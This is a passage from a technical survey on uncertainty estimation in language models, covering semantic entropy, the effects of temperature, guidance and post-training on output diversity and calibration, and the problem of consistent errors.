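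McCabe and colleagues ranked eleven scores by how well they detected wrong answers. The corrected count of meanings, the eigenvalue count and kernel language entropy shared the top places. The corrected entropy, though a better estimate of entropy, came fourth or fifth, and standard semantic entropy was in the bottom five. A good estimate of how many different meanings a model might express can therefore be more useful than the entropy itself for ranking questions by how likely the model is to get them wrong.

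*Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem with evidence theory, which can assign some belief to answers that have not appeared. The paper reports significantly better results than earlier methods.

Majority agreement has the opposite bias, because it picks the most frequent answer and then reports that answer's share of the same samples. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time. Among five samples, one answer must appear at least three times, and the share of the more frequent answer averages 69%. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) removes this bias by choosing the answer from one batch of samples and measuring its share in another. In the example, that share averages 50%, which is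 the model's true probability of giving the answer.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral, using difficult questions, including questions from the expert-level test Humanity's Last Exam. In most cases, the method had a lower calibration error than asking the model to state its confidence. But they stress that even a perfect estimate of the share of answers that agree measures agreement, not correctness, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

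### Getting more from each sample

More samples reduce these errors but take more computation. Fadeeva and colleagues found that when answers were only two to four tokens long, 30% to 50% of the samples in a set of ten repeated an earlier one word for word. Such repeats are useful when only the text is available, because their frequency indicates how probable the answer is. But if the token probabilities are available, an answer's probability can be calculated the first time it appears.

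Fadeeva and colleagues replace random sampling with beam search, which extends several partial answers at a time and keeps the most probable ones at each step. This produces distinct answers, and the method weights each one by its probability. In their example, a model asked who sang "Thriller" assigns 39% to "Michael Jackson", 19% to "M. Jackson" and 34% to "Prince". Beam search finds all three answers and gives Michael Jackson a confidence of 58%, the sum for the two forms of his name. With five random samples, at most two would name him in about 35% of trials.

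Beam search improved the dissimilarity score on all six models. The prediction–rejection ratio rose from 0.505 to 0.543 for the Llama base model and from 0.206 to 0.252 for the Gemma instruct model, but only from 0.477 to 0.478 for the Qwen base model. Three to five candidates were often enough. The advantage disappeared for answers longer than about seven tokens, because exact repeats are less common in longer answers and the ten most probable answers cover less of what the model might generate.

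Another approach pushes the model towards meanings it has not yet expressed. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) replaces an important word in a finished answer and lets the model continue from there. Park and Cho (2025), in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, instead adjust each step of generation, lowering the score of any token that would make the new answer resemble an earlier one in meaning.

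Steering creates disagreement that the model would not normally show, so each answer needs a weight equal to its original probability divided by its probability under steering. Suppose steering raises the probability of "Bassanio" from 10% to 40% and lowers that of "Shylock" from 90% to 60%. Each "Bassanio" then counts as 0.25 of an answer and each "Shylock" as 1.5. Six "Shylock" answers and four "Bassanio" answers have total weights of 9 and 1, matching the original 90% and 10%.

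With 16 samples from Llama 3 8B, this method raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.68 to 0.77 on CoQA and from 0.79 to 0.84 on TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it rose only from 0.88 to 0.89. The steered answers take longer to produce because each depends on the ones before it, so they can't be generated in parallel. The unequal weights also make the 16 answers less informative than 16 equally weighted ones. In these tests, they were as informative as at least six or seven equally weighted answers.

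### What a good AUROC establishes

An AUROC applies to the mix of questions in the test and may not hold for another mix.

Suppose a test has 100 easy questions, of which a model gets 90 right, and 100 hard ones, of which it gets 30 right. Its semantic entropy is 0 on every easy question and 1.3 bits on every hard one. The AUROC for the whole test is 0.81, as high as in the original studies. But within each group, semantic entropy doesn't distinguish the questions the model got right from those it got wrong. A specialist who asked only hard questions would find an AUROC of 0.5.

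The AUROC also does not measure how probable an error is. Suppose an alarm based on semantic entropy flags 70% of wrong answers and 25% of correct ones. If half of all answers are wrong, 74% of the flagged answers are wrong. If only 5% of all answers are wrong, 13% of the flagged answers are wrong, although the AUROC is the same in both cases.

This matters when a method is used outside the laboratory. In the study by Kuhn and colleagues, OPT answered about half of the TriviaQA questions correctly. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages that came with some of their questions because the models made too few errors to study when given them. A system that has such passages would make fewer errors, so a much larger share of its alarms at the same threshold could be false. To turn an entropy of 1.30 bits into a probability of error, an engineer needs known answers to questions like those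 the system will receive.

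## How sampling settings and post-training change diversity

Those known answers must also come from the same model with the same sampling settings. Changing either can widen or narrow the spread of samples without affecting the model's knowledge.

### Temperature and top-p

If every possible answer is a single token, we can write the temperature formula in terms of the answers' probabilities instead of their raw scores:

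$$p'_k = \frac{p_k^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A temperature of 0.5 raises each probability to the power of 1/0.5 = 2, which gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives new probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.59 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, removes the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With $p = 0.8$, only the first two answers remain, so the third never appears, however many samples are drawn.

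| Settings | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 1.04 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.55 |

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 60% at temperature 1, and its probabilities are calibrated, so A is right on 60% of questions like this one. At temperature 0.5, A appears in 78% of the samples but is still right on only 60% of such questions. An engineer who has enough questions with known answers can also use the temperature to repair calibration, as Lamb and colleagues do.

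Longer answers complicate this because temperature acts on each token separately. Suppose "Shylock" has a total probability of 60%, divided equally among six wordings that begin with different tokens, and "Bassanio" has 40% in a single wording. Suppose also that the first token determines the rest of the answer. At temperature 0.5, the six Shylock wordings have a combined weight of $6 \times 0.1^2 = 0.06$, and Bassanio has a weight of $0.4^2 = 0.16$. Bassanio now appears in 73% of answers, so lowering the temperature has changed the majority answer.

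### Guidance in image models

Text-to-image models have a comparable setting, the weight of classifier-free guidance, a method that Ho and Salimans introduced in 2022. As the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) explains, it needs only one network. During training, the procedure leaves out some of the prompts at random, so the network learns to predict the noise in an image both with a prompt $c$ and without one. The sampler then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

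$$\hat\varepsilon = (1+w)\,\varepsilon(x_t, c) - w\,\varepsilon(x_t, \varnothing)$$

Here $\varnothing$ stands for the missing prompt and $w$ is the guidance weight. At $w = 0$ the sampler uses the ordinary prediction for the prompt. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) describes the result as approximately a sharpened distribution. By Bayes' rule, it is

$$p_w(x \mid c) \propto p(x \mid c)\; p(c \mid x)^{w}$$

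where $p(c \mid x)$ is how strongly an image suggests the prompt. The finished images follow this formula only roughly, because the sampler applies the exaggeration separately at each noise level.

The extra factor makes images that clearly fit the prompt more likely. Suppose that without guidance the prompt "a bird" produces robins and penguins equally often, and that $p(c \mid x)$ is 0.9 for the robins and 0.6 for the penguins. A weight of 4 multiplies the ratio of robins to penguins by $(0.9/0.6)^4$, or about 5, so robins make up 84% of the images. Raising the weight to 8 increases their share to 96% without any further training of the model.

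Researchers usually measure this loss by recall, roughly the share of real images that are close to a generated one, and by the Vendi score, an effective number of distinct images. In *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026), both measures fell when the guidance weight of Stable Diffusion v1.4 rose from 3.5 to 7.5. Choosing more varied starting noise raised diversity at every weight in that range. *Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) reports recalls between 0.52 and 0.59 for five image models under standard guidance. Varying the guidance strength with the gap between the two predictions improved both image quality and recall.

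Users accept the loss of diversity because guidance makes images sharper and more faithful to the prompt. That is sensible for someone who wants one good picture of a bird, but the proportion of robins in guided samples is a poor measure of how often the word "bird" refers to a robin.

### The optimum of training with a reward

Post-training changes the distribution itself. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns which answers people prefer and the language model then trains to earn a high reward. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$:

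$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over the new model's answers, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the best possible $\pi$, the quantity $r(y) - \beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ must be the same for every answer. Otherwise, moving a little probability to an answer with a higher value would improve the total. Solving for $\pi$ gives

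$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose two answers start out equally likely, their rewards differ by 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5. The training multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so the split becomes 88 to 12. The split is the same whether that answer scored higher for being true or for being longer and more polite.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood. On this reading, the new model's spread represents uncertainty about the truth only if the reward is evidence about the truth and $\beta$ weights that evidence correctly. Developers choose $\beta$ for other reasons, mainly to balance reward against fluent, varied text.

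Without the penalty, the best strategy is to give all the probability to the answer with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They also note that when a model produces only its best answer, a user loses the means to measure its uncertainty.

### Rewards for correct answers

Rewarding a model for correct answers also removes calibrated spread. Developers use this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding.

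Suppose a model cannot distinguish between the questions in a large group, and the first of two answers is right for 60% of them and the second for 40%. If the model samples the answers in those proportions, it is calibrated but right only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time. If it always gave the first answer, it would be right 60% of the time. Training that rewards only correctness therefore pushes the model towards always giving the first answer. Its accuracy rises by eight percentage points and its samples all give the same answer, although it still cannot tell which questions have which answer.

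A KL penalty slows this process but does not change its direction. The average rewards are 0.6 and 0.4, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the first answer's odds of 1.5 again grow by a factor of $e^2$, and its share rises to 92%. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also makes the general point that the pressure comes from maximising the average reward and that the penalty only opposes it.

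Pretraining has no such effect, because its log loss favours the true proportions, here 60 to 40, as in the coin example.

### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave an early public measurement of how post-training changes a model's probabilities. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the pretrained model's probabilities for the options A to D closely matched how often those options were correct. After post-training, the match was much worse.

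Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the comparison to free-text answers. They drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and tested whether self-consistency was calibrated. They ran more than 650 experiments on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using four sets of questions on mathematics and general facts.

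Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including models with less than a billion parameters. Many of the instruct models were miscalibrated, and these were usually overconfident. A version of Mistral 7B that had gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then direct preference optimisation (DPO) was significantly miscalibrated. The base model and a version with only SFT were better calibrated. SFT trains on example answers with the log loss, while DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

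Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the base models' calibration to the log loss. If a model gave its most frequent answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer was right 60% of the time, a simple correction would lower the loss, and long pretraining should find it. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no correction of this kind would lower the loss. The rest of the explanation is partly conjecture, and it requires that the model can predict how often it will give each answer before it writes the first token.

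A model does not meet this requirement when it reasons step by step, because its answer depends on reasoning it has not yet written. Base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were underconfident. On school problems, their most common answer was almost always right but often had only a small lead over the others, so wide disagreement among the answers was a poor sign of error.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that post-trained Qwen3 models had lower calibration error and higher AUROC than their base versions, across model sizes and for all three methods of estimating uncertainty. So post-training does not always damage calibration, and we can't infer from the GPT-4 result whether it did so in a particular newer model.

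Evidence from reinforcement learning on checked answers agrees better with the arithmetic above. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report that this training improves reasoning but makes models far too confident in their wrong answers. They attribute this to a conflict between accuracy and calibration, because changes to a model that raise its accuracy can counteract those that lower its calibration error.

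### Where the diversity goes

Measuring diversity, unlike measuring calibration, doesn't require questions with known answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters whose developers released a version from each stage of training. They drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how far apart the outputs were in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

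| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its diversity in supervised fine-tuning, where it learned to imitate about 2.3 million reasoning examples from only two other models. Instruct started from that narrowed model and regained some variety by training on data from more sources, but then lost much of it in DPO. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises an earlier study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. The two results are compatible if the effect of supervised fine-tuning depends on how varied the example answers are, since a model that perfectly imitates two similar teachers will be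 as narrow as they are.

Liu also found that after alignment, all sampled answers had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions. Semantic entropy is zero for these questions, so it cannot rank them.

The narrowing is easy to miss because outputs can vary more in wording while varying less in meaning. On creative-writing prompts, Think's score for word variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. This casts some doubt on the finding in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) that a form of reinforcement learning left diversity intact, because the evidence was Self-BLEU, which measures shared word sequences rather than meaning. Self-BLEU was 24.0 after the training and 23.7 for the instruct model.

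In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), instruct models wrote less varied stories than base models, and larger instruct models generally wrote less varied stories than smaller ones.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95, although the developers recommend temperature 1 for the base model. These settings would remove the 10% answer from the three-answer example, so each model's measured diversity is lower than that of its full distribution. Using the same settings for every model keeps the comparison fair, but the percentages might differ at temperature 1.

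### When narrowing is right

Some of this lost diversity consisted of mistakes. If training teaches a model that the first answer is right, samples that all give that answer accurately reflect what it has learned.

In the Olmo results, the base model solved 56% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Think solved 93%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points, to about 80%. Concentrating the base model's samples on its most common answers would therefore have achieved about 80% at most, and the remaining 13 points came from better answers. The same method added only 0.4 points for Think, because its samples already agreed.

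Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects by measuring diversity again among correct outputs only. On HumanEval, a coding test, less than 10% of the diversity loss remained, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. The remaining share was 38% on another coding test, 57% to 64% on mathematics and 83% on a test of following detailed instructions. They conclude that reduced diversity is mostly a gain on some tasks and a real loss on others.

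This division is only partly informative about uncertainty. Two correct programs that solve a problem in different ways add to diversity without indicating any doubt, so losing one of them doesn't make errors harder to find. Finding errors depends on how much the samples still vary on questions that the model gets wrong. A rise in agreement from 60% to 95% is justified if accuracy on the same questions has also risen to 95%. In the example of the 60–40 questions, agreement rises to 100% but accuracy is only 60%. The overconfidence that Ma and colleagues describe is also a case where agreement exceeds accuracy, and it leaves errors that every sample repeats.

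### Typicality bias and verbalized sampling

The KL formula preserves the original proportions between answers with equal rewards, so preference training should in theory leave a hundred equally good jokes as varied as before. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, offer an explanation of why it doesn't. People tend to prefer familiar text, and the reward model learns this preference along with the others. Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

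$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Among equally good answers, the bias acts like a lower temperature. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2, so probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, as they would at temperature 0.5. Resetting the sampler to temperature 1 would not undo this, because the change is in the model's weights.

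To check for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct. The raters gave higher helpfulness scores to the answers to which a base model assigned higher probability, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 for one base model and 0.65 for another. This is good evidence that the bias exists. The estimates don't determine how much a given model's diversity falls, because they use the average probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, and because $\beta$ differs between training runs.

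*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a remedy that changes only the prompt. A model asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same joke each time, so the new prompt asks for five jokes together with their probabilities. In creative writing, this raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Much of the gain came from asking for several answers at once. For jokes, the average diversity score was 30.0 with the ordinary prompt, 58.8 with a request for a list, and 62.5 with a request for probabilities as well. For poems, the scores were 11.4, 18.3 and 21.9.

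These results qualify the claim by Karouzos and colleagues that changes at the time of use cannot restore diversity. They based this claim on finding that diversity did not return when they made the Think models answer without reasoning, but they did not test prompts that ask for several answers. Post-trained models apparently retain many alternatives that rarely appear in repeated samples from an ordinary prompt.

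*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out that tests of verbalized sampling mainly concern diversity, rather than whether the stated probabilities measure uncertainty. For closed questions such as naming a US state, Zhang and colleagues compared the stated probabilities with how often each answer occurs in a body of text, and that frequency is unrelated to whether an answer is correct. In other work, asking models to state a distribution over possible answers lowered calibration error on several datasets but raised it for a small Qwen3 model on hard mathematics problems.

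The probabilities a model states can also differ from the frequencies in its samples. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes models that correctly report a coin's 70% chance of heads but do not produce heads at that rate when asked to toss it. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models matched the distribution of human responses more closely when they stated it than when they answered many times. For models' own predictions, which method works better varies. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) found that probabilities estimated from samples were better calibrated than stated ones for GPT-4.1-mini, but more overconfident for GPT-5.4-nano.

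### Training that keeps or restores the spread

If maximising the average reward causes the narrowing, a different reward should prevent it, such as the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. For the 60–40 questions, the average reward for giving the first answer a probability $q$ is then $0.6\log q + 0.4\log(1-q)$, which is highest at $q = 0.6$. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested such rewards on problems with checkable answers. Models trained with them solved about as many problems as models trained on success alone, and kept some probability on every plausible answer. Models trained on success alone gave sharper probabilities and had a worse log loss.

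*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome that received it, so that rare successes count for more. This makes each outcome's probability proportional to its average reward. Two outcomes with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 would then have probabilities of 60% and 40%.

Other methods leave the samples narrow and train the model to state its confidence separately. In what *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) calls reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, the model writes an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. Part of the reward is a score that is highest, on average, when the confidence equals the chance that the answer is right. Ma and colleagues instead separate the training signals for reasoning and confidence. Their method matched the accuracy of a standard form of RLVR and had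 the best calibration of the methods they compared. An engineer who uses either method should rely on the stated confidence, since neither method guarantees that repeated answers will disagree at a rate that matches the real uncertainty.

Base models can also help correct the confidence scores of post-trained models. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used this approach to reduce the expected calibration error of a Llama 3.1 8B model on medical questions from 25.2% to 5.4%, after SFT and DPO had made it overconfident. The error of GPT-4o fell from 21.2% to 7.0% when the much smaller Gemma 3 12B guided the correction.

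*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that generated text can be more or less varied than the collection a model should imitate, depending on the model and the data. Additional supervised fine-tuning brought diversity closer to the collection's in both cases. However, a model that matches the variety of human stories may still be miscalibrated about facts.

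## Consistent errors and harmless variety

Post-training can make a model give the same wrong answer in every run, and some questions have many good answers. A model's answers can therefore agree or differ, and be right or wrong in either case. This table shows the four combinations, using invented answers.

| Case | Question | Answers in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent and right | In which country was Marie Curie born? | Poland (10) |
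| Consistent and wrong | What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney (10) |
| Varied and wrong | When did India add Dogri to its constitution's list of languages? | 1992 (4), 1967 (3), 1971 (3) |
| Varied and acceptable | What is one essential component of the fire triangle? | Heat (4), fuel (3), oxygen (3) |

The capital of Australia is Canberra, and Dogri joined the list in 2003. The fire triangle consists of the three things a fire needs, so all three answers to that question are right. Semantic entropy is 0 for both the Curie and Australia questions, and 1.57 bits for both the Dogri and fire triangle questions.

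Sample spread is a good error signal only if consistent errors and harmless variety are rare. Suppose a score records only whether the samples agree. If $a$ is the share of wrong answers that are consistent, and $b$ is the share of acceptable answers that are varied, then

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{a+b}{2}$$

When 10% of the errors are consistent and 10% of the acceptable answers are varied, the AUROC is 0.90. It falls to 0.60 when those shares are 50% and 30%. The score is no better than chance when the two shares add up to 100%.

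### Why every sample can contain the same error

One cause of consistent errors is a common misconception in the training data. Suppose 90% of the texts that answer some question repeat a myth. Training on more text of the same kind would not help, because log loss is lowest when the model gives the myth 90% of the time. Ten samples then all repeat the myth in 35% of trials, or in 88% at temperature 0.5 if each answer is a single token.

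A false premise in the prompt can have the same effect. An example from psychology is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" People readily answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. A language model that accepts the premise may also answer "two" in every run.

Reasoning can also go wrong at the same step each time. If a price rises by 10% and then falls by 10%, it ends 1% below where it started, because $1.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$. A model that cancels the two changes will answer "unchanged" every time. Its explanations may differ in wording, but they all contain the same mistake.

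### A test on common misconceptions

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, measured how well semantic entropy detects errors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite misconceptions. They sampled five answers per question. Average semantic entropy was higher for wrong answers (0.115) than for correct ones (0.060), but the AUROC was only 0.58.

Probes did much better, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.92. A probe is a simple classifier that takes as input the numbers a network computes internally while processing text. Cho and colleagues trained theirs on answers labelled as correct or incorrect.

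Cho and colleagues asked Qwen2 7B whether answers were true and compared its replies with a classifier based on the model's internal activity. On TruthfulQA, the replies had an AUROC of 0.48, against 0.93 for the classifier. The gap largely disappeared on three sets of more ordinary questions, where the replies had AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95.

The comparison favours the probes in two ways. They were trained on labelled TruthfulQA answers, while semantic entropy needs no labels, and they were tested on answers supplied by the dataset instead of the model's own. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA did poorly on three other datasets, with average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66. Training on several datasets raised the averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 for models with at least a billion parameters.

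The sampling settings may also have hidden some disagreement. Cho and colleagues used temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9, which together can remove an answer that a model would give 15% of the time at temperature 1.

Park and Cho found an AUROC of 0.88 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, so the questions alone cannot explain the figure of 0.58. The two studies used different models and sampling procedures, and the result may also depend on how the researchers judged whether answers were correct.

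### Looking behind unanimous answers

Semantic entropy is zero for every question on which all samples agree, so it cannot rank these questions. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) ranks them using the raw scores that the model computes before the softmax. The softmax discards the overall level of these scores. For example, raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 12, 11 and 10.

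Ma and colleagues group the samples by meaning as usual. They then average the raw scores $z$ of the chosen tokens and reverse the sign. If all $n$ answers have the same meaning, the result is

$$U = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} z(x_{i,t})$$

where $T_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$ and $x_{i,t}$ is its token at position $t$. A lower value, which Ma and colleagues call lower energy, should mean a more reliable answer. They reason that raw scores tend to be higher on material like that in the model's training.

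The proposed score was tested with Qwen3 8B and ERNIE 21B on a Chinese question set and TriviaQA. On questions where all samples agreed, its AUROCs were between 0.59 and 0.67, while semantic entropy's was necessarily 0.50. Across all questions, its AUROCs were 0.75–0.81, compared with 0.70–0.77 for semantic entropy.

These gains are modest, and it is unclear how far they would carry over to other models. The log loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not directly determine the overall level of the raw scores. Engineers would have to check for each model whether that level is linked to reliability.

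### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

A model may also repeat a wrong answer to a question that it can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) collected questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then put them into new settings. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, a student called Bob, who only needs to pass a test, answers questions from his friend Alice.

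Some answers became wrong. Simhi and colleagues measured the model's certainty by the probability of the first token, by that token's lead over the second most probable token, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated correct answers from errors. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still counted as certain.

Simhi and colleagues found that confident errors recurred across the two settings more often than chance would explain. They compared the TriviaQA questions that Llama 3.1 8B got wrong with low semantic entropy in each setting. Of the questions in either set, 17% were in both, compared with 3% for random sets of errors of the same size. Instruct models were more confident in their errors than base models. About 20% of the Mistral base model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruct version's errors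 had one of at least 0.9.

Samples can still disagree often when the first token has a probability of 0.5, so repeated sampling would reveal some of these errors. The 10% to 40% range also excludes questions the model never knew the answer to, including those on which it had learned a misconception.

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, found a similar range of 9% to 43%. It also tested whether the models had the knowledge by adjusting the models' internal activity towards correct answers. This corrected up to 22% of the errors on questions that a model had answered correctly before, but less than 8% of the errors on questions it had consistently got wrong.

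### Errors that survive rephrasing

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues proposed a test to separate errors that a change of prompt can correct from those it cannot. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, another set of factual questions. For each question they also tried up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five sampling settings, none of which added information.

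They call an error a "semantic illusion" if at least one variant produces the correct answer. If none does, but the model expresses uncertainty at least once, they classify the error as expressed uncertainty. They call an error a "confabulation" if the model is wrong every time and never expresses uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" to mean nearly the opposite, an error that changes with the random seed.

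The table gives the results with ten paraphrases and the share of errors that seven uncertainty-based detectors missed. In one version all the instructions asked only for an answer, while in the other, one instruction invited the model to say "I don't know".

| Type of error | Share, answers only | Share, "I don't know" allowed | Missed, answers only | Missed, "I don't know" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
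| Some variant gives the right answer | 62% | 64% | 36% | 36% |
| Never right, sometimes unsure | 2% | 32% | 23% | 31% |
| Never right, never unsure | 36% | 4% | 34% | 50% |

Allowing "I don't know" as an answer turned most of the persistent errors into expressions of uncertainty. The detectors missed half of the few that remained. The same methods corrected about 30% of the recoverable errors they detected, but no more than 4% of the persistent ones. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of the persistent errors.

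Persistent errors can be inconsistent, because a model can give a different wrong answer to each paraphrase of a question. This may be why the detectors detected recoverable and persistent errors about equally well when the instructions were only to give an answer.

The standard for "recoverable" is also low, since one correct answer is enough. For a typical recoverable question, only 13% to 17% of the 30 paraphrases produced the right answer. A model that guesses correctly 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one correct answer in ten independent attempts, and a 79% chance in 30. Kim and colleagues accept that more variants can only move errors from persistent to recoverable, so they treat the persistent share as an upper limit on missing knowledge.

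### Do consistent errors refute semantic entropy?

Farquhar and colleagues originally proposed semantic entropy only for detecting arbitrary errors, and Cho and colleagues likewise explain their result by distinguishing uncertainty from incorrectness. On this view, a weak result on questions chosen to provoke confident mistakes reflects the method's intended scope rather than a defect.

That is a good defence of the method, but it makes the central claim less informative. If arbitrary errors are defined as those that vary from run to run, a measure of variation is almost bound to find them. Users need to know how many of their system's errors are arbitrary, and they can't learn that from the samples. *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that most current uncertainty scores measure internal consistency rather than correctness, and may create a false sense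 of safety.

### Questions with more than one acceptable answer

Variety is harmless when several answers are acceptable, for example when the question is ambiguous. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" The answer could be "dyslexia" or "anagram", depending on whether the user means a learning disability or a word game, and asking the user would settle it.

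Other questions are clear but have several right answers, like the one about the fire triangle. If a model divides its probability equally among $N$ right answers, the entropy is $\log_2 N$ bits. With eight right answers, the entropy is 3 bits, even though every answer the model gives is correct.

Creative tasks are the extreme case of harmless variety. Ten different poems about the sea have the maximum semantic entropy for ten samples, even though the task has no single correct answer. Ten different birth dates for one person have the same entropy, but at least nine of them are wrong.

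### What happens to the scores

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain mathematically why disagreement works as a signal when there is only one right answer. Let $p^*$ be the true distribution of answers and $p$ the model's distribution. The model's expected log loss then has two parts:

$$-\sum_y p^*(y)\log p(y) = H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)$$

The entropy $H(p^*)$ of the true distribution is aleatoric uncertainty. The KL divergence measures how far the model is from that distribution, and Tomov and colleagues treat it as epistemic uncertainty.

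When there is one right answer, $H(p^*)$ is zero and the KL divergence is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer. If the model spreads its probability widely, every answer gets a low probability, including the right one. High entropy therefore guarantees high epistemic uncertainty.

Low entropy is reassuring only if the model's average log loss is low. Suppose a model counts as confident when it gives one answer at least 95% probability. If that answer is wrong, the right one has at most 5%, which gives a log loss of at least 3.0 nats. With an average loss of 0.5 nats, confident errors can make up at most 17% of all questions. If the model is confident on 80% of questions, at least 79% of its confident answers must then be right. With an average loss of 2 nats, which a question set full of misconceptions might produce, that minimum falls to 17%.

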